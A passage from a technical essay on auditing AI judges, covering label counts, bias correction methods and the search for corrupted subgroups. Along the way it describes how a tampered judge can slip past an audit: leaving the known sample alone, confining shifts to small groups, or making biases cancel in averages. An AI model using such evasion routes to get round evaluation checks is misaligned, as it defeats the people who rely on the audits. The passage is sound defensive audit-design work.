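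The earlier release decision, in which a bias of 0.15 points would matter, shows how many more labels an auditor needs because of these ordinary errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, a manipulation can move one answer's score by at most 4 points, so it must change the scores of at least 3.75% of the answers to overstate the average by 0.15. If the judge otherwise matched people exactly, 79 labels with no discrepancy would be enough to support the release at 95% confidence. With a σ_D of 1, the auditor needs 381 labels.

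Human labels are also less certain than ballots. A paper ballot records the voter's own choice, and a full hand count settles who won if the set of ballots is complete and unaltered. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, call an audit without strong evidence of this "mere theater". Officials can check it by counting the ballots and reviewing how they were stored, but no similar check can establish that a rater's opinion is correct.

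An election audit only has to protect the result, so it can ignore errors too few to change the winner. With a 5% margin, a machine could misread almost 2.5% of the ballots without changing who won. But when someone uses a judge to look for rare dangerous answers, wrong verdicts on 2.5% of the items could include every dangerous answer.

### A limit on every test

No test can detect a change confined to items outside its sample, even a test that uses more of the data than the average or a count of errors does.

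Suppose two judges give the same scores except on a share p of the items, where someone has changed the second judge's scores. An auditor tests both judges on the same n randomly drawn items, using the same human labels and, if the judges or the test involve randomness, the same random numbers.

With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the sample contains none of the changed items. The data from the two audits are then identical, so the test must give the same answer for both judges. If it raises an alarm, that is a false alarm about the untouched judge. If it doesn't, it has missed the change in the other judge. Every sample without a changed item therefore leads to one error or the other. Adding up the probabilities of these samples gives

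false alarm probability + miss probability ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ

Nothing in this argument depends on the size of the change, the noise or the method of analysis. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power has error probabilities that add up to 0.25. For p = 1%, it therefore needs

n ≥ ln(0.25) / ln(0.99) = 137.9

or at least 138 labels. The next table gives this minimum for other shares, along with the highest power that any test could have with 200 random labels and a 5% false alarm rate.

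| Share of items changed | Minimum labels for 80% power | Highest possible power with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 138 | 92% |
| 0.5% | 277 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 23% |

For the 500 answers with the altered phrase, no analysis of 200 random labels can detect the change more than 68% of the time, however large the change is.

The minimum of 138 labels is slightly lower than the 161 needed to find an extra 1% of errors in a judge that otherwise never errs. To reach 138, the auditor would have to know which items were at risk, recognise any change to them with certainty, and raise an alarm at random on a fifth of the samples that contained none of those items. These random alarms would use up the permitted 5% of false alarms and catch the manipulated judge in some samples that contained no evidence against it. An auditor who raises an alarm only after seeing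 a changed item needs 161 labels.

In most audits, noise matters far more than this limit. For a half-point shift on 5% of the answers, the limit is 28 labels, but a test of the average needs about 12,560. The limit is mainly useful for ruling out plans that can't work. For example, no statistic would let a team with 200 labels reliably detect tampering on one answer in a thousand.

The argument assumes that every item is equally likely to enter the sample. If the auditor labels only items from a suspected group, or deliberately includes more of them, the chance of missing the group falls, and so does the minimum.

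The assumption can also fail in the manipulator's favour. Someone who knows in advance which 200 answers people will label can leave those alone and change any of the other 99,800, and no test on the labels will detect it. To prevent this in election audits, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues recommend choosing the starting number for the random draw with 20 rolls of ten-sided dice at a public ceremony, as Colorado does. They warn that anyone who knew the number before the order of the ballots was fixed could arrange for the audit to pick ballots that supported a false result. An auditor of an AI judge can take the same precaution by recording all the judge's scores before drawing the sample.

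## What correcting the average leaves uncorrected

Average correction adjusts the judge's overall average by the bias found in the human labels. It works even when someone has tampered with the judge and nobody has noticed. But the scores for one topic or one model can still be badly wrong when the overall average is right.

### Subtracting the average difference

The basic form of prediction-powered inference subtracts the average D in the labelled sample from the judge's average over all the items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine predictions but few measurements. It requires no assumptions about how accurate the predictions are.

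In the running example, suppose the judge's scores for all 100,000 answers average 3.50. On the 200 labelled answers, the judge scores 0.30 points higher than people on average. The corrected average is 3.50 − 0.30 = 3.20, with a 95% confidence interval of

3.20 ± 1.96 × √(σ_D²/n + σ_J²/N)

N is the number of unlabelled answers, almost 100,000 here, so the second term is negligible and the interval runs from 3.06 to 3.34.

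The method works because, over the whole collection, the judge's average score minus the average D equals the average human label. A random sample estimates the average D without systematic error, no matter how the judge arrived at its scores.

If someone adds a full point to every score before the auditor draws the sample, the judge's average becomes 4.50 and the average D becomes 1.30, so the corrected average is still 3.20. If only 5% of the answers gain half a point, the judge's average rises by 0.025. The rise in the sample's average D depends on how many of those answers the sample contains (0.015 for six, 0.035 for 14), but it averages 0.025 over many samples. The corrected average therefore has no systematic error, and its standard error grows by less than 1%.

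A team should correct the average whether or not a test finds a bias. With 200 labels, a test detects a bias of 0.1 points only 29% of the time. A team that corrected only after a significant result would leave the bias in place in the other 71% of samples. When it did correct, it would usually subtract too much, because a bias this small tends to reach significance only when the sample overestimates it. On average, almost half the bias would remain.

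The labels must come from a random sample, and the judge must have scored that sample in the same state as everything else. If the team measured the 0.30 difference before someone raised every score by a point, it would report 4.20 instead of 3.20. The team could reuse the old human labels if the current judge rescored those answers, as long as the manipulator could not recognise the answers and leave their scores unchanged.

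The judge also must not have learned from the labelled sample. Arawjo warns against even informal changes, such as rewording the prompt after seeing where the judge and people disagree. If the labelled answers appeared in the judge's instructions as worked examples, the judge might copy the human scores. The average D would then be close to zero, so the team would correct nothing.

### Correcting a pass rate with the judge's error rates

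For pass/fail judges, Lee and colleagues recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the judge's sensitivity, q₁, which is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, which is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge's pass rate is

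p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term counts correct answers that pass, and the second counts wrong answers that pass. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate.

Lee and colleagues' example judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. If it passes 60% of answers, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50% correct. Subtracting the average D gives the same result, because the judge's pass rate is 10 points too high.

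The two methods give different results when the team applies old measurements to new answers. Suppose 80% of a new batch is correct and the judge's error rates haven't changed. The judge now passes 78% of answers. The Rogan-Gladen formula correctly gives 80%, while subtracting the 10 points measured earlier gives 68%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because teams often measure a judge on one collection of answers and use it on another.

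The formula is more sensitive than simple subtraction to tampering that happens after the measurement. Suppose half the answers are correct and someone makes the judge pass 40% of wrong answers instead of 30%. Its pass rate rises from 60% to 65%. With the old error rates, the formula gives 58.3%, because it divides the extra 5 points by 0.6. Subtracting the old 10-point bias gives 55%. A fresh random sample makes both methods valid again.

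Rogan-Gladen estimates are also less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples from the same population, the variance of these estimates is never smaller than that of basic prediction-powered inference. The table applies the variance formulas to Lee and colleagues' judge, assuming 200 labels on randomly chosen answers, half the answers correct and unlimited judge verdicts.

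| Estimate of the share correct | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++, which weights the judge's scores | ±5.5 points |

In this case, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than using the human labels alone. When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that both must be at least 85% before the correction can improve precision. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough to reduce the variance. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

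Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rival models, using human votes on a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 percentage points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for basic prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 for PPI++. Win rates range from 0% to 100%, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals ruled out very little.

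### How many labels a correction can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels a judge can save when scores are pass/fail. The limit applies to every unbiased correction that uses uniform random samples and treats the judge as a black box. If the judge agrees with people on at least half the answers, but its agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the correction can save at most half the human labels, however many verdicts the judge gives. On questions with two possible answers, the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

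Suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge agrees with people on 80% of its answers. In the best case, the judge fails every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones. Each group makes up 20% of all answers, so half of the answers the judge fails are right. ρ² is then 0.375, and 125 human labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 200 without it. The reduction in human labels approaches one half only when both the model and the judge are nearly perfect.

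Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings for real models on MMLU and MT-Bench. The savings exceeded half only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, and were often well below half. The limit doesn't apply when judging an answer is substantially easier than producing it. More elaborate sampling can also do somewhat better.

### The error that remains in each group

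An average correction subtracts the same number from every score. If a share p of the items gained δ points, an exact correction subtracts pδ. The changed items are still (1 − p)δ too high, and the others become pδ too low. The table shows the result for four changes to a previously unbiased judge.

| Change to the scores | Subtracted from every score | Error left in the changed answers | Error left in the other answers |
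|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 answers gain 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | (none) |
| 5,000 answers gain 0.5 | 0.025 | +0.475 | −0.025 |
| 500 answers gain 2 | 0.01 | +1.99 | −0.01 |
| 50,000 answers gain 0.3, the other 50,000 lose 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 or −0.3 | (none) |

The correction completely removes a uniform shift. When the half-point shift affects only 5% of the answers, those answers keep 95% of their error after the correction, and the other 95,000 gain a small error. If the manipulation produces errors that cancel out in the average, the correction changes nothing, because the average was already right.

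With only 200 labels, the correction will vary around 0.025 with a standard error of 0.071, so in about 36% of samples the team would raise the scores instead of lowering them. The interval for the overall average allows for this uncertainty, but it contains no information about the affected group.

The remaining error matters when people use scores for individual answers. Suppose a team shows users only answers that score at least 4.0, and the tampering affects medical answers. A medical answer that people would score 3.6 gets 4.1 from the tampered judge and 4.075 after the correction, so users still see it.

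The Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't correct individual verdicts either. In the example with a 60% pass rate, the judge passes 45 correct answers and 15 wrong ones out of every 100, and it fails five correct ones. The formula shows that 50 answers are correct but not which verdicts to reverse.

### Why a common correction doesn't change rankings

If model A scores higher than model B, it still scores higher after we subtract the same number from both. Suppose the 100,000 answers come from ten models, with 10,000 from each, and the judge overrates one model by 0.3 points. The judge's average bias is then 0.03 points. After we subtract exactly that from every score, the favoured model is still 0.27 points too high and the others are 0.03 too low, so its advantage is still 0.3.

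Correcting the overall average can still leave the wrong model first. Suppose people would give the favoured model an average of 3.50 and its closest rival 3.60, but the judge gives them 3.80 and 3.60. The correction lowers both scores by 0.03, to 3.77 and 3.57. The overall average and its confidence interval are right, but the favoured model still ranks above its rival.

Dorner and colleagues show that enough data will produce the right ranking if the bias remaining in every model's average is less than half the smallest true gap between models. A bias that is small only on average across the models doesn't guarantee this. They also point out that a judge's bias can vary widely between models, so a team has to estimate it again for each new one.

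Dividing the 200 labels equally gives 20 per model. With a σ_D of 1, the minimum detectable shift for each model is 2.8/√20, or 0.63 points, about twice the favoured model's 0.3-point advantage. A test of that model alone would detect the bias only about 27% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 88 labels per model, or 880 in total.

The team could instead correct each model with its own 20 labels, without testing for bias first. This removes the favoured model's systematic advantage but adds sampling error to every comparison. The difference between two corrected averages has a standard error of √(2/20), or 0.32 points, which is as large as the bias the correction removes. If the favoured model is really 0.1 points behind its rival, the corrected averages will put the two in the right order only about 62% of the time. However, the confidence interval includes this sampling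 error, so the team can see that it doesn't know which model is better.

### One set of error rates for several models

With the Rogan-Gladen formula, a team could avoid labelling every model's answers by measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity on an old model and using them to correct each new model's pass rate. Lee and colleagues' proof supports this when the judge's error rates are the same for every model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examines what happens when they differ.

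With shared error rates, the estimated difference between two models is simply

(p_new − p_old) / J

Dividing by a positive J keeps the models in the same order as their raw pass rates and widens every gap between them. This is appropriate when a gap is real, because an imperfect judge makes real differences look smaller. With a J of 0.3, a true difference of 5 points appears as 1.5 points in the raw pass rates. But the division also widens any gap that the judge created by treating the models differently.

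Let Δq₁ and Δq₀ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the new model minus those on the old one. Fiedler derives the resulting error in the new model's estimated accuracy:

error = [θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀] / J_old

Suppose the new model is right on 75% of questions, and the judge passes 84% of its correct answers, compared with 90% for the old model. Specificity is the same for both. The numerator is 0.75 × (−0.06), or −4.5 points. The new model's accuracy then comes out 7.5 points too low if J is 0.6, and 22.5 points too low if J is 0.2.

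Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid this problem if the models share labels. Fiedler proves that, under shared error rates, PPI++ is correct for a new model only with a weight of 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen formula. When each model has its own labels, PPI++ can instead use the weight that minimises the variance. That weight approaches zero as J does, so the estimate then relies almost entirely on the human labels.

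Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. In one set, he fixed the gap in J between the models at 0.05 and varied the judge's quality. The 95% intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate J, and even less often as J fell. In the other set, he fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. When the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts and its intervals were less reliable. PPI++ with separate labels kept its coverage close to 95% throughout. The Rogan-Gladen formula with separate labels removed most of the bias but gave much noisier estimates.

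### A corrected comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. A random third of the questions formed the labelled sample, and the rest formed the test set.

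For the shared correction, he measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a team might when comparing a new model with an established one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, and the gap in J with its 95% interval.

| Subject and judge | Gap in J | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | PPI++, separate labels |
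|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
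| Law, Gemma 4 | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.03) | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.04) | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 21.8 points behind with the other judge. Both 95% intervals were entirely below zero. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, which gave Qwen a 12.7-point lead in the raw verdicts. The shared correction then divided that lead by Qwen's J of 0.38, which raised it to 33 points.

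The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts in all eight comparisons. Its 95% interval and the raw interval both missed the true difference in the same six. The raw verdicts were sometimes right by luck. In law, for example, Mistral Large overestimated each model's accuracy by about 39 points, so the two errors almost cancelled.

PPI++ with separate labels missed the true difference in one of eight comparisons. In biology, it got the sign right but overestimated Gemma 3's lead by about 9 or 10 points. The overestimate was almost the same with either judge, so the likely cause is an unlucky draw of labelled questions. The estimate relies heavily on those questions when J is low.

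Some of the judges' apparent errors may also be reasonable verdicts. The judges graded the reasoning, while the answer key shows only whether the model chose the right option. If a model reaches the right option by poor reasoning, a judge that marks the answer wrong would seem to have made an error. This doesn't fix the problem with the shared correction, because a judge that grades reasoning will still treat models differently if one of them reasons less clearly.

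### Which gaps the labels could reveal

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before using the same error rates for different models. He treats a gap in J that differs clearly from zero as a strong warning, but he does not assume that sharing error rates is safe when no such gap appears. In his data, the interval for the gap excluded zero only in biology, yet in mathematics the shared correction still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead with both judges, when the models were really 0.3 points apart.

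The widths of his intervals imply that the samples could detect a gap in J with 80% power only if it was at least 0.16 to 0.24, depending on the subject and judge. In mathematics, 430 labelled questions were too few to reliably detect the gap of 0.12 for Mistral Large. But by Fiedler's formula, the judge's different error rates on the two models were enough to lower Gemma 3's estimated accuracy by 5.4 points. Detecting a gap of 0.12 would take about 1,100 questions, with labels for both models.

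A gap in J can also hide larger differences in the error rates behind it. In engineering, Mistral Large failed 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, and it passed 71% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 65% of Qwen's. These differences partly cancel in J because the judge has lower specificity but higher sensitivity on Gemma 3's answers. They add up when the two models' pass rates are compared, because both lead the judge to pass more of Gemma 3's answers. The interval for the gap in J included zero, but the interval for the gap in specificity did not.

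Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, which Fiedler also recommends, would have given a warning there and for Mistral Large in mathematics. It would not have helped with Gemma 4 in mathematics, where neither rate differed significantly between the models. The check also requires labels for every model, which undoes much of the reduction in labeling that made shared error rates attractive. A team regains that reduction only if it can keep using the same judge and models in later evaluations.

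### When separate labels reverse the verdict

In Arawjo's synthetic comparison of two versions of a feedback tool, the judge rewards length, and the correction works because each version has its own labels. A hypothetical student tests both versions on 60 interview practice sessions. The 95% interval for the raw difference runs from −1.15 to +0.98 points, so the student would reasonably conclude that plainer, shorter writing had no effect.

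With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected interval runs from 0.53 to 2.32 points in the plain version's favour, which includes the true advantage of 1.5. The student doesn't have to know that the judge rewards length, or even measure the length of the answers. The labels show how far off the judge is on each version, and the correction uses the difference between the two errors.

Pooling the same 30 labels to estimate a single bias would have left the plain version exactly 0.08 points behind. Checking agreement between the judge and the student would not have revealed the problem either, since their intraclass correlation was 0.83.

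Fifteen labels were enough here because the simulated judge had little noise apart from its length bias. The corrected interval extends about 0.9 points on either side of the estimate, so the same sample would usually have missed an advantage half as large. In the running example, 15 labels for each of two models would give a margin of ±0.72 points on a scale from 1 to 5. An advantage of 1.5 points out of 25 is only 0.24 points on that scale, far too small to detect.

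### The cost of separate corrections

A correction for one group uses only that group's labels, so the total number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of groups. The next table assumes equal groups and a σ_D of 1 in each.

| Groups corrected separately | Labels per group from a total of 200 | Minimum detectable shift in each group | Total labels to detect a shift of 0.2 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
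| 1 | 200 | 0.20 | 197 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.28 | 394 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.40 | 788 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.63 | 1,970 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.89 | 3,940 |

Comparing models takes more labels. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two models takes 393 labels for each model, as it does when comparing a judge before and after a change. Ten models need 3,930 labels, before any allowance for the 45 possible pairs.

Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to each model separately, so using a judge doesn't remove the need for human labels on every model. Suppose ten models each answer about 80% of questions correctly, and a team wants to detect a 5-point change in the accuracy of any one of them. Without a judge, the team would need about 5,000 human labels across the ten models. With a judge that agrees with people on 80% of each model's answers, even the best possible correction would require about 3,100.

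Correcting each model separately also misses errors that affect only some of a model's answers. If the judge overrates one model only on medical questions, that model's correction lowers all its scores slightly, and its medical scores stay too high. Correcting ten models separately on each of five topics would involve 50 groups. In the running example, detecting a shift of 0.2 points in every group would take about 9,000 labels in total, even after accounting for the samples covering almost a tenth of each group.

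## Searching for corrupted groups that nobody has named

An auditor who knows which answers someone has changed needs about 31 labels from that group to detect a half-point shift. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to search through many groups, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the auditor tests 20 separate topics at the usual 5% level, an unbiased judge will fail at least one test in 64% of audits.

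The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 topics, each test may raise a false alarm in only 0.25% of samples, so a topic's average D has to be 3.02 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. For 80% power, the true shift must be 3.86 standard errors instead of 2.80. The required number of labels grows with the square of this multiple, so testing 20 topics requires 1.9 times as many labels per topic as testing one. The table gives the number of labels required to detect a half-point shift in one group that makes up 5% of the answers. Groups may overlap, so a list can contain far more than 20 of this size.

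| Groups tested | Threshold in standard errors | Increase in labels | Labels needed in the changed group | Random labels needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | none | 31 | 630 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1.9 times | 60 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 2.4 times | 75 | 1,490 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 3.1 times | 96 | 1,920 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 5.0 times | 158 | 3,170 |

A search through 20 topics therefore needs about 1,200 labels, less than a tenth of the 12,560 that a test of the overall average needs to detect the same change. The number of labels needed depends little on the length of the list and much more on the size of the groups, because a random sample contains few items from a small group. If the auditor divides the collection into 1,000 groups of 0.1% each, finding a half-point shift in one of them would take about 96,000 random labels, almost the whole collection in the running example.

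With only 200 labels, each of the 20 topics gets about ten, and the corrected tests would detect a half-point shift in one topic about 7% of the time. Picking out the most extreme topic instead of testing all 20 works no better. Even if the judge treats every topic alike, the topic that looks most overrated will appear about 0.59 points too high on average. A topic with a real half-point shift will rank first only about 41% of the time. The auditor can still use the top topic as a lead and label new answers from it. That second test involves one group, so it needs no correction, but the lead will often be wrong.

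### Bounds for overlapping groups

The Bonferroni correction is too strict when groups overlap. If one group is all medical answers and another is medical answers from model A, their averages tend to rise and fall together, so testing both doesn't double the chance of a false alarm. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to measure how much the overlap matters.

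To apply their procedure to a judge, the auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled answers, with replacement, so that some answers appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor measures how far the average D in each group has moved from its value in the original sample, giving less weight to small groups, and records only the largest movement. After several hundred repetitions, the auditor takes the 95th percentile of these largest movements as a margin for all the groups and converts it into a bound for each one. In large samples, there is a 95% probability that all the bounds are correct, and the auditor may look at the results before deciding which of those groups to report.

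The simplest version gives useless bounds for small groups because its margins widen quickly as groups shrink. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the movements so that the margin for any group above a chosen size shrinks with the square root of its number of labels, as it does in an ordinary confidence interval. This slightly widens the bounds for the largest groups.

A test of the method used artificial data in which a model's errors grew from one end of a range to the other. The groups were the 55 intervals with endpoints at tenths of the range, and the task was to certify intervals whose average squared error was below a limit. The table gives the share of qualifying intervals that the rescaled bounds certified, with a target of a 90% chance that all the bounds were right.

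| Labelled items | Certified, limit 0.5 | Certified, limit 0.4 | Runs in which every bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 4% | 84.0% |
| 200 | 27% | 9% | 81.0% |
| 400 | 43% | 24% | 84.5% |
| 800 | 61% | 46% | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | 74% | 63% | 88.0% |

These figures measure power to certify good groups, which differs from power to find bad ones. With 200 labels, the bounds certified only about a quarter of the qualifying intervals at the easier limit, and at least one bound was wrong in 19% of runs instead of the intended 10%. In a harder experiment, the auditor tried to certify intervals on which a model's prediction ranges contained the truth more than 90% of the time. The model's overall rate was 90%, so many intervals were probably close to the limit, and even with 1,600 labels the auditor certified only about 6% of the qualifying intervals.

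To flag bad groups, Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee, because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. They limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with a threshold that rises with its rank. With 20 topics and a 5% rate, if only one topic looks bad, its p-value has to be below 0.0025, as with Bonferroni, but if five look bad, all five can be flagged as long as each p-value is below 0.0125. The method therefore helps when someone has corrupted several groups, but hardly at all when they have corrupted only one.

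Cherian and Candès applied the method to 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which people who did not reoffend were wrongly rated high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than the average. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. The outcomes came from records covering two years, so nobody had to label thousands of cases by hand.

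### Learning where the judge is wrong

An auditor who checks a list of groups can miss a corrupted group that isn't on it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, use the data to find the group instead. They check whether models that predict the risk of an event give predictions that are too high or too low for some part of the population. For an AI judge, D takes the place of the prediction error.

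Feng and colleagues split the labelled cases in two. On one part, they train several models to predict the error from each case's features. For each model, they then sort the cases in the other part from the largest predicted error to the smallest and add up the actual errors in that order, giving more weight to cases with larger predictions. If a bad group exists and one of the models has learned to recognise it, that model's running total climbs steeply at first and then levels off or falls. The test uses the highest point that any of the totals reaches, and the position of that peak suggests how large the group is. To set the threshold, they simulate outcomes for a model whose errors are exactly as large as the auditor will tolerate.

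The model has to be tested on separate cases, because a flexible model will always find a pattern in the cases it was trained on, but this uses up labels. Suppose 5% of the answers gain half a point and half the labels go to training. Even if the model learned to pick out exactly the changed answers, the test half would need about 630 labels, for a total of 1,260. If the model selects 10% of the answers, including all the changed ones, the average shift in its selection halves and the test half needs twice as many labels. Feng and colleagues recover some of the loss with cross-validation, in which every case is used for training in some rounds and for testing in another.

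They applied the test to a model that predicted patients' risk of dying within a year at a San Francisco hospital. The model was trained on data from 250,000 patients, and they audited it with samples of 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 other patients, repeating the experiment 40 times. The test looked for groups whose risk the model underestimated by more than 2.5 percentage points. The test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. Plots of the results pointed to patients under 60 whose risk the model put above 40%.

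Feng and colleagues say that earlier methods for identifying bad groups typically needed tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, so theirs is a large improvement. But hospitals already record deaths, whereas checking an AI judge requires a person to label each answer. At two minutes per answer, 4,000 labels take about 133 hours and 8,000 take about 267. A well-funded audit could manage that once, but a team that labels 200 or 300 answers at a time could not. More teams could collect the 400 to 1,600 labels used in Cherian and Candès's experiment, though that is still several times what most of the judge studies described earlier collected.

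The groups in the simulations by Feng and colleagues were also large, making up 25% to 80% of the population. A group of 5% gives a model far fewer examples to learn from. In a training half of 630 labels, about 31 would come from the changed answers, and their average D would be 0.5, give or take 0.18. The model would have to detect that difference without any label marking which answers were changed.

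### Why no method covers every group

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) points out that it makes no sense to demand fairness for every possible group, because any imperfect classifier treats the group of people it misclassified badly. Testing a judge on every possible group fails for the same reason. Among 200 labels from an unbiased judge with a σ_D of 1, about 100 answers will have a positive D. These answers form a group with an average D of about 0.8, which is eight standard errors from zero. Fresh labels would reproduce this result because the group is defined by the error.

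A group therefore has to be defined by something other than the human label, such as topic, length or wording. Even then, a rule flexible enough to pick out any set of answers could always fit the noise in a particular sample. Statistical guarantees for infinitely many groups need a limit on this flexibility. The usual limit, which Cherian and Candès's bounds for infinite collections also require, is a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of items that the groups can divide in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2, because an interval can't include the two outer points of three without the middle one.

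Testing only a few broad groups isn't enough either. Suppose a judge adds half a point to model A's medical answers and model B's legal answers, and subtracts half a point from A's legal answers and B's medical answers. If the four sets are equally large, the average D is zero for each model and each topic, and the bias is visible only in combinations of model and topic. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, and it can arise by accident or by design.

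With 20 yes/no features, an auditor can define about a million groups by requiring some of the features. As the table above shows, correcting for a million tests raises the number of labels only fivefold, provided that the changed group isn't tiny. Computers can check a million groups, but 100 features give about 10³⁰, which no computer can check one by one, so the auditor needs a shortcut.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a shortcut is as hard as agnostic learning, a well-known problem in learning theory. The learner receives examples with yes/no labels and a fixed class of rules, and must find a rule in the class that predicts the labels nearly as well as the best one. "Agnostic" means the learner can't assume any rule in the class is perfect. The proof uses a weaker version, in which the learner only has to do noticeably better than a coin toss whenever some rule in the class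 can.

Suppose a judge overrates half of all answers and underrates the other half, but overrates 80% of the answers in a group that makes up a tenth of the collection. The rule "overrated if in the group, underrated otherwise" is then right about 56% of the time, so a bad group gives a rule that does better than chance. Conversely, if a rule does better than chance, either the answers it labels overrated or the remaining answers must contain an unusual share of overrated ones. A fast method for finding such groups would therefore give a fast method for finding such rules, and vice versa.

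Theorists have strong reasons to think that no fast method can find corrupted groups in every dataset, even when the groups are simple, such as those defined by combinations of yes/no features or by a threshold on a weighted sum of features. But Kearns and colleagues stress that ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. They used linear regression to search for unfair treatment across 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

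In *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that auditing all groups defined by a threshold on a weighted sum of features is hard even when the data is well behaved, with every feature following a normal curve. Deciding whether a bad group exists, without identifying it, is also hard. They found an efficient approximate method for the case where the threshold passes through the centre of the data, so that each group contains half of it. They also note that heuristics such as linear regression come with no guarantee, so there may still be a bad group when one of them fails to find it.

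### Tests that need no groups

An auditor can avoid choosing groups by looking at the whole distribution of D. Offsetting shifts leave its average unchanged but spread it out. If 5% of the answers gain a point and another 5% lose one, the variance of D rises from 1 to 1.1. For errors that follow a normal curve, the variance of a sample of n labels has a standard error of √(2/n) when the true variance is 1. The number of labels needed to detect the change is therefore roughly

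n = 7.85 × 2 / 0.1² = 1,570

or about 1,600. But a variance test is sensitive only to large shifts, because the increase in variance depends on their square and the number of labels on the square of that increase. If the same 10% of answers moved by half a point instead of a full point, the test would need about 25,000 labels.

Detecting a manipulation takes far fewer labels when the groups are known. The earlier offsetting shifts of 0.3 points, up for model A and down for model B, raise the variance by 0.09. A variance test needs about 1,900 labels to detect this increase, while comparing the average D of the two models needs about 87 labels in total to detect the shifts.

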